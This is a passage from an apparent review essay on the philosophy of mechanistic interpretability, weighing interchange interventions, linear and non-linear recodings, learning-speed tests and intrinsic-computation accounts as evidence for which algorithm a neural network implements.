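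The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. These models can still pass the test because only their answers after an intervention are scored. If the recoding sends each swap to activations that produce the right name, a model passes even if it gives the wrong name without an intervention.

The method failed on one of five versions of the largest model, each trained from different random starting weights. No recoding matched the algorithm, even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not fitted the recoding well enough. When they used different names for fitting and testing, even a 16-layer recoding failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a reversible network still reached perfect accuracy, and a rotation reached fairly high accuracy. So the recodings of the untrained model probably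 depended on the particular names used to fit them.

However, testing on new inputs does not always reveal a false match. In the experiment with three pairs, the test objects were new random lists of numbers, and the algorithm that the network had not been trained on still passed.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without complicated recodings, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. It was small enough for them to search exhaustively in two ways.

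They first searched the network for circuits, which are parts that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. There are so many because a neuron's activations do not determine which values count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.2 as 1, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1 as 1. Some of these choices conflict with what happens in the next layer, but many do not.

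Their second method started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved 100 per cent accuracy. Together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers. This offers some hope for large models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in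 its last few layers alone.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network could store a value twice, just as a computer can keep a backup. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that an exact match between a detailed model and a simpler one under interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each of the simpler model's variables. Explanations that propose different algorithms are harder to reconcile than explanations that differ only in location. Choosing the smallest circuit would not help much, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject an explanation for involving one more neuron than another.

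### Why adding causation is not enough

Putnam claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The theorem comes close to proving this for neural networks. Chalmers had replied to Putnam that the mapping must also hold in situations that never arise, and that the state must be divided into parts that can change separately. The new recodings meet both requirements, at least for interchange interventions, because each variable has its own coordinate and swapping any coordinate has the predicted effect. Adding causation to the matching account therefore still leaves it trivial.

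Chalmers had described the basic trick, in which every part of a system keeps a record of all the other parts. He thought that no realistic system could do this, because the records would soon become enormous. The proof avoids the problem by using real numbers, since a single number with infinitely many digits can hold a record of any length. Actual computers store only finitely many digits. An activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, far too few to identify every sentence. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to networks on real computers, although the recodings often worked in experiments run on them.

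Chalmers could also object that the new coordinates are not separate physical regions, because each depends on all the neurons in its layer. This objection would exclude the recodings but also rotations, so we would have to reject the best evidence that trained networks compare pairs of objects.

### Implementation as a minimal notion

Geiger and colleagues recognise the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument. But they are willing to accept its conclusion because, as with the recoded XNOR circuit, an investigator gains complete control of the network in the algorithm's terms. On this reading, the proof shows how to control a network through any algorithm one likes. They compare it to theorems showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure. People usually welcome those theorems because they reveal something about how successful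 agents must work.

They therefore treat implementation as a minimal notion and require a good explanation to also help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down too, provided the child can tell the directions apart. The recoding of the two-neuron network gives us no reason to expect the right answer for a new kind of object, because its 240 entries concern only the sixteen original inputs.

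The reversible networks that Sutter's team used learned suitable recodings in most of the experiments, though they failed in particular cases, such as the algorithm that stores the first object. Geiger and colleagues are therefore too reassuring when they add that Sutter's team found such recodings strikingly difficult to identify and could not learn them even with reversible networks of several layers.

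The control is real, but we learn little about the network from it. Anyone with the 240 entries can make the two-neuron network behave as either circuit predicts, but only because someone worked out those predictions first. We count a change to the activations as "setting B1 to 0" because it has the effect that B1 is supposed to have. Sofia did the same in Jørgensen and colleagues' dialogue when she rejected every action that would have counted against her model. The statement "if B1 had been 0, C would have been 1" is then true whatever happens inside the network. Geiger and colleagues are entitled to call this implementation, but in that sense, learning that a network implements an algorithm adds almost nothing to knowing that it solves the task.

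### Is any restriction enough?

To learn more than that, researchers have to restrict the recodings. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear recodings if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers will have to balance a recoding's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so.

The theorem supports the claim that an explanation by an algorithm is relative to a choice of permissible changes, since the same network can match every algorithm for its task when all changes are permissible. It does not establish the stronger thesis about basic operations, which says that the restriction should come from the steps the network performs. A limit on complexity could also rule out the 240 entries, without any reference to those steps.

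But not just any restriction is enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear recodings can find variables that a network does not use. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a language model gets an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

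Suppose that the new gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and that the position along the verb direction is −0.5 for both. Suppose also that the model writes "is" when this verb number is negative and "are" when it is positive. We recode the two numbers as their sum and their difference (verb minus gender), which is a rotation by 45 degrees and a change of scale. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman", and the difference for "the man" is 0.5. If we give "the man" the sum from "the woman" and keep its own difference, the gender number becomes 0 and the verb number becomes 0.5. The model then writes "are", as though the subject's gender controlled the verb, although nothing in the model depends on the gender neuron.

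The researchers found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B when it added two-digit numbers. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model has a variable for the carry, swapping its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations. A rotation followed by a linear recoding of two coordinates seemed to find one. But when the researchers removed both coordinates from the model's activations, its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the coordinates to add, though it does not prove that they are unused, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

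The gender neuron gives the thesis its best support here. The swap passes a test for a variable that links gender to the verb, and the recoding is about as simple as possible. We know the result is misleading because no operation in the network takes the neuron's activation as an input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also appeal to facts about language, such as that gender does not determine the number of an English verb, but such facts are not available for every task. They admit that it is hard to define what it means for two directions to operate independently in a network. A list of the network's connections is enough to show that a neuron with no outgoing connections is unused. But in a real transformer, every later attention head and MLP receives the whole residual stream, so the connections alone rarely show which directions the model uses.

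## Tests for the operations a network actually uses

If researchers accept any reversible recoding, they can match a large enough network to every algorithm for its task. They can avoid this by accepting only certain kinds of recoding. To decide between recodings, they can also look for evidence in how the network handles unfamiliar inputs, how quickly it learns, how its parts are organised, or how closely it resembles other networks.

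### Linear recodings and the onion

Researchers usually accept only linear recodings, such as rotations, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. Geiger and colleagues give a plausible reason for this limit. If a weighted sum of activations recovers information, later parts of the system can easily use it, especially in a neural network, whose layers take weighted sums anyway.

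Using only linear recodings, researchers have located variables that language models use in arithmetic, factual recall and judging sentiment. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But most researchers have searched only with linear methods, which weakens the evidence that non-linear storage is absent.

Small recurrent networks provide a clear counterexample. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores all the information it retains in one list of numbers, the hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. Even the smallest, with 48 numbers in its hidden state, repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without a mistake.

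The researchers first looked for a separate set of rotated coordinates for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Neither search succeeded in the smallest networks. They then examined the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. In a small network, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so the network stored each position at a different scale. The researchers call this an onion representation, because each scale is like a layer.

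Suppose a network stored the symbols 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. To change the second symbol to 3, we would subtract 0.7 and add 0.3, which gives 4.32. No rotation could separate the three symbols, because there is only one number to rotate. Csordás and colleagues intervened in a similar way. They multiplied the old and new symbols' lists of numbers by a factor that depended on the position, then subtracted the old list and added the new one.

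The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network repeated the altered sequence correctly.

| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Someone who accepted only linear recodings would conclude that the smallest networks do not store the symbols separately. The search succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input, so it was not too weak for networks of this size.

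The researchers found the non-linear onion recoding by looking at how the gates write to the hidden state, so their evidence came partly from the network's own operations and not just from how well the recoding fitted. In the two largest networks, however, the linear and onion interventions both succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, so success alone does not show how a network stores the symbols.

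Allowing linear recodings can also be too permissive, as the example of the unused gender neuron showed. Forbidding non-linear recodings therefore excludes some correct descriptions and still allows some misleading ones.

### Penalties and controls

Researchers could instead allow any recoding but prefer simpler ones, measuring how complex a recoding must be to reach a given accuracy. Sutter and colleagues found that in the Pythia language models, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training went on. We would expect this if training gradually made the algorithm's variables easier to read from the activations.

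But nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity an improvement in accuracy justifies. A modest rule would reject any recoding that takes longer to write down than the behaviour it explains. It would exclude the long list of entries that recoded the two-neuron network, but it would not settle most of the difficult cases.

A recoding's complexity also depends on the operations we use to build it. We can describe the onion recoding briefly if we can multiply by a different scale at each position, but a reversible neural network might need several layers to approximate it. So to penalize complexity, we need a list of basic operations for the recoding as well as for the machine.

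Untrained networks are a useful control. If a recoding matches an algorithm to random weights as well as to trained ones, the match is not evidence of what the network has learned. The most powerful recodings that Sutter and colleagues tried failed this test on the task with repeated names.

A wrong algorithm can still pass this test, because a trained network contains structure that a random one lacks, and a recoding can use that structure to make the algorithm fit. The random-network control shows how much of the match the recoding could have produced by itself, but it does not compare two algorithms that both match the trained network better than the random one.

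### Predicting a network's mistakes

Another test is whether an algorithm helps us predict what a network will do with new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that we should expect it to help only if its variables correspond to something the network uses. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect those variables to have the right values for a new input.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used variables located by distributed alignment search to predict whether the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model says whether a price is between two others. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answers yes if both are true.

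Suppose the familiar questions are in dollars and the new one asks whether 7 lira is between 5 and 9 lira. To test whether the model represents that 7 is above the lower limit, we take a dollar question that it answers correctly, such as whether $8 is between $10 and $15. The answer is no, because 8 is below 10. We replace the activations for "above the lower limit" in this question with those from the lira question. If the model has processed the lira question properly, its answer to the dollar question should change to yes. Huang and colleagues repeat this with several familiar questions and with each variable, and call the method counterfactual simulation.

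They compared it with two methods that do not use the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations at the last token of the question.

The table gives results for one altered version of each task. A score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For methods with several versions, the table shows the best score.

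| Task | What changed | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Repeated name | Language of the names | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall | Examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text added | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Following an instruction | Length increased | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

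Huang and colleagues tested two changes for each task, and counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and on price ranges the probe did better, with 0.96 against 0.91. This pattern supports the argument for prediction. Many features of a network's activations correlate with correct answers on familiar questions, but fewer continue to do so when the questions change.

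The test depends on starting with a good algorithm. The multiple-choice exam covers subjects from law to algebra, but the proposed algorithm describes little more than the format of the questions. On the familiar version of the exam, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

Huang and colleagues suggest that when two recodings have similar interchange intervention accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes. Prediction scores generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy, but not when that accuracy was close to 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

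They did not use the method to choose between rival algorithms, though, and these may share the variable that predicts the mistakes. Any sensible procedure for the price task has to register somehow that the price is above the lower limit. If this variable predicts errors, that is good evidence that the model uses it, but little evidence about the steps before and after it.

### Identifying an algorithm by how a network learns

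People who can already play badminton learn tennis faster, presumably because they can reuse some of what they know. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters apply this idea to identify a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other functions.

Researchers trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. A network might double x and then add 2, or add 1 to x and then double the result. Suppose it then has to learn 4x + 2. If it doubles first, it only has to replace "multiply by 2" with "multiply by 4". If it adds first, it has to make two changes, because 4x + 2 is 4 times (x + ½). The reverse is true of 4x + 4, which is 4 times (x + 1). A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster.

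The researchers used six such pairs of functions and assigned a network to an algorithm if at least five pairs agreed. Of 100 networks, they classified 13 as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified. If each pair's result were a coin flip, they would have classified about 22 networks, and the probability of classifying 67 or more would be less than one in ten trillion.

But the pairs are not independent. A network that learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2 will probably also learn 8x + 8 faster than 8x + 2, whatever the reason. The result shows that the networks differ consistently in what they learn easily, but not that different algorithms cause the difference.

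The number of changes also depends on what counts as one change. Since 4x + 4 is twice 2x + 2, a network using either algorithm can compute 4x + 4 by doubling its final output. If this is a single change, there is no longer a reason to expect a network that doubles first to learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. This could also partly explain why so many more networks seemed to add first. So the method needs a list of basic operations before it can predict anything, and the list must include the changes that learning can make in one step.

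In two further experiments, Morrison and colleagues divided shapes into two groups and trained networks to classify images of them. A network could detect each group as a whole or every shape separately. A network that detects whole groups should be slow to learn a new grouping, but quicker to learn a task in which another property, such as colour, has the opposite effect. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the researchers classified 29 as detecting groups and 24 as detecting separate shapes. With three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

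Other methods mostly failed to detect these differences. In the first experiment, for example, a linear probe recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer. This is unsurprising, because both are simple functions of the input, but it means that finding a value in the activations does not show that the network uses it. The researchers also could not reliably predict the classifications from the weights.

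Morrison and colleagues built a simple network that shows why the method may replace the search for a network's operations instead of finding them. The network multiplies its input by 2 and adds 2. With ordinary training, it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. They then changed the learning rule to also penalise differences between the network's weights. Because both weights were 2, changing them together became easier, and the network learned 4x + 4 faster. By the test, the network now adds first, although they hadn't changed the network itself.

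Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, accepts this consequence and proposes that how quickly a network learns other functions makes it true that the network implements a particular algorithm. The algorithm therefore depends on the learning rule and the training data. The joint paper instead leaves open whether the test detects hidden parts or gives us a new idea of what an algorithm is.

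The new idea changes the question when we want to explain a single output. Given the input 3, the simple network computes 6 and then 8. If the 6 had been 7, the output would have been 9. This is true under either learning rule, because the network doesn't learn while it computes the answer. If the network had added first, it would have computed 4 and then 8, and changing the 4 to 5 would have produced 10.

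Learning speed is still relevant if we want to explain how a network will adapt to a new task. We are then studying the network together with its learning rule, and we can intervene on the training data. To use the result as evidence about the network's steps, we also have to assume that learning changes those steps one at a time. We cannot apply the test to a network that has stopped learning, and the test may require too much training data for the largest language models.

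### Interventions that belong to the system

Two papers from June 2026 try to derive the acceptable interventions from the physical system. They concern consciousness, but their account of computation does not depend on whether any computer is conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) argues that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on computations that a system performs because of its own organisation, not because of how an observer labels its states. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines this idea formally.

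The definition starts with a partition, which sorts a system's physical states into groups that each count as one computational state. A partition is intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

- Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
- Admissible interventions have regular effects on the groups and on what we can measure.
- Renaming the variables makes no difference.
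- What the states do determines how we group them, whatever anyone takes them to mean.
- The current group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

Admissible interventions and measurements are those that belong to the system's own physical organisation.

Kanai and Ma illustrate the definition with a machine that has two registers, x and y, and outputs x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x differs from the input and 0 otherwise. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and every input is 1, the first four outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0.

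A second machine gives the same outputs but has no registers, only a separate component for x and for y at every step. If we hold the register y at 0 in the first machine, its outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0. If we set only the first y component to 0 in the second machine, its outputs become 0, 0, 1, 1. To get four zeros, we have to set the first three y components to 0. Because one change to the first machine corresponds to several changes to the second, Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different internal organisations.

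The example depends on counting the register as one component that lasts through time. This is reasonable for a register that an engineer can point to, but we do not know in advance what the lasting components of a language model are. There is also a risk of circularity. We need to know which interventions are admissible to find out which groups of states are the system's own, but the admissible interventions are the ones that the system's own organisation supports.

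Ma and Kanai avoid the circle by conceding that a scientific theory, not the system alone, has to supply the system's boundary, variables and possible interventions. Once these are fixed, the system's responses determine the right level of detail, given a criterion for choosing it. They argue that the choice of variables is still not arbitrary, because a poor choice can lead to false predictions, whereas swapping the labels 0 and 1 cannot.

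This improves on Sofia's approach of accepting only those interventions that have the predicted effects, because a theorist who specifies the interventions first can turn out to be wrong. But we may not be able to choose between two sets of variables by experiment if each comes with its own interventions and all the predictions about those interventions are true. Kanai and Ma also acknowledge that a system may have intrinsic partitions at several levels of detail, and that they have no rule for choosing one. They allow that a system's natural units could be mixtures of its hardware components, so we cannot use their definition to reject a recoding merely because it combines several neurons or gates.

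### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to find out whether two networks run the same algorithm than to find out which algorithm it is. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether the algorithm is the same in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

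Nobody can examine every such network, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its performance of the task. They then measure how well weighted sums of one variant's activations can reproduce another's. If variants of the first network resemble each other no more than they resemble variants of the second, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, called congruity, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison cannot distinguish the networks.

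Congruity between networks was tested on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six procedures written by hand, with 100 networks made for each. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

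The score also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on the task with repeated names. Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve it differently. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, and 0.13 between them. But two pairings of a GPT-2 model with a Pythia model had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain. If a small model and a large one share a procedure, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

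To use the method, researchers must already know enough about how a network works to tell which components they can safely alter. The method also depends on the level of description they choose. For example, sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order are different procedures at one level and the same procedure at another. Because the comparison uses weighted sums, it could miss a similarity between a network with an onion representation and one that stores the same symbols linearly.

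### The original and recoded circuits

Suppose an engineer builds the original XNOR circuit and the recoded one. The original compares B1 with B2. In the recoded circuit, a four-input gate computes the whole answer, D2, and nothing depends on D1. Can the tests show that only the original gets its answer by comparing the pairs?

If we treat the values as ordinary numbers, allowing only linear recodings rules out the one we need to find B1 and B2 in the recoded device. In that recoding, changing B1 from 0 to 1 raises D2 when B2 is 1 and lowers it when B2 is 0, whereas a linear recoding would change D2 by the same amount in both cases. But in binary arithmetic without carrying, B2 is 1 + D1 + D2, so the recoding is linear. For example, if D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, the sum is 2, or 10 in binary, and dropping the carry leaves 0. XNOR gates perform this kind of arithmetic, so it is a fairly natural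 choice for these devices. Whether the limit rules out the recoding therefore depends on which kind of addition we treat as basic.

A penalty on complexity favours whichever variables we start with, because recoding takes one XNOR operation in either direction. If we start with the engineer's wires, we will prefer B1 and B2 for the original device and D1 and D2 for the recoded one, but these choices are simpler by only one operation. Untrained controls do not help, because nobody trained either device.

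The two devices give the same output for all sixteen inputs, so we can distinguish them by prediction only when something unusual happens. Suppose a weak voltage makes the first gate in each device register a mismatch when the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). In the original, B1 becomes 0 and the output is wrongly 1. In the recoded device, D1 becomes 0, but D2 and the output are still correctly 0. If we translate this into B1 and B2, both comparisons are wrong and the errors cancel out. Huang and colleagues' method checks each variable separately, so it would predict a wrong answer from both devices and be right only about the original. Someone could still say that the recoded device compares the pairs, but they would have to explain why a fault in one gate always affects both comparisons.

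Learning speed can also distinguish the devices, depending on the learning rule. Suppose the second comparison must change from XNOR to AND, which gives a different result only when A3 and A4 are both 0. If we write each gate as a table of inputs and outputs, one row must change in the original. In the recoded device, four rows of the larger gate must change, one for each combination of A1 and A2. A rule that corrects one row at a time would therefore teach the original faster, but a rule that replaces whole gates would need one replacement in either device.

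Sun and Toneva's comparison should also separate them. We can replace the gate for D1 with any other gate without affecting the recoded device's output, but we cannot do this with the gate for B1. Variants of the recoded device would therefore reliably share only D2, which is not a weighted sum of B1 and B2 in ordinary arithmetic.

Kanai and Ma's account leads to a more direct test. They require the components that carry a computation to help produce the system's actual behaviour, which rules out idle parts. The engineer can remove the gate for D1 without changing any output, but removing the gate for B1 leaves the original unable to respond to the first pair. This is the clearest difference between the devices, and the engineer can find it without recoding. However, the test does not show whether the gate with four inputs makes the same comparison inside.
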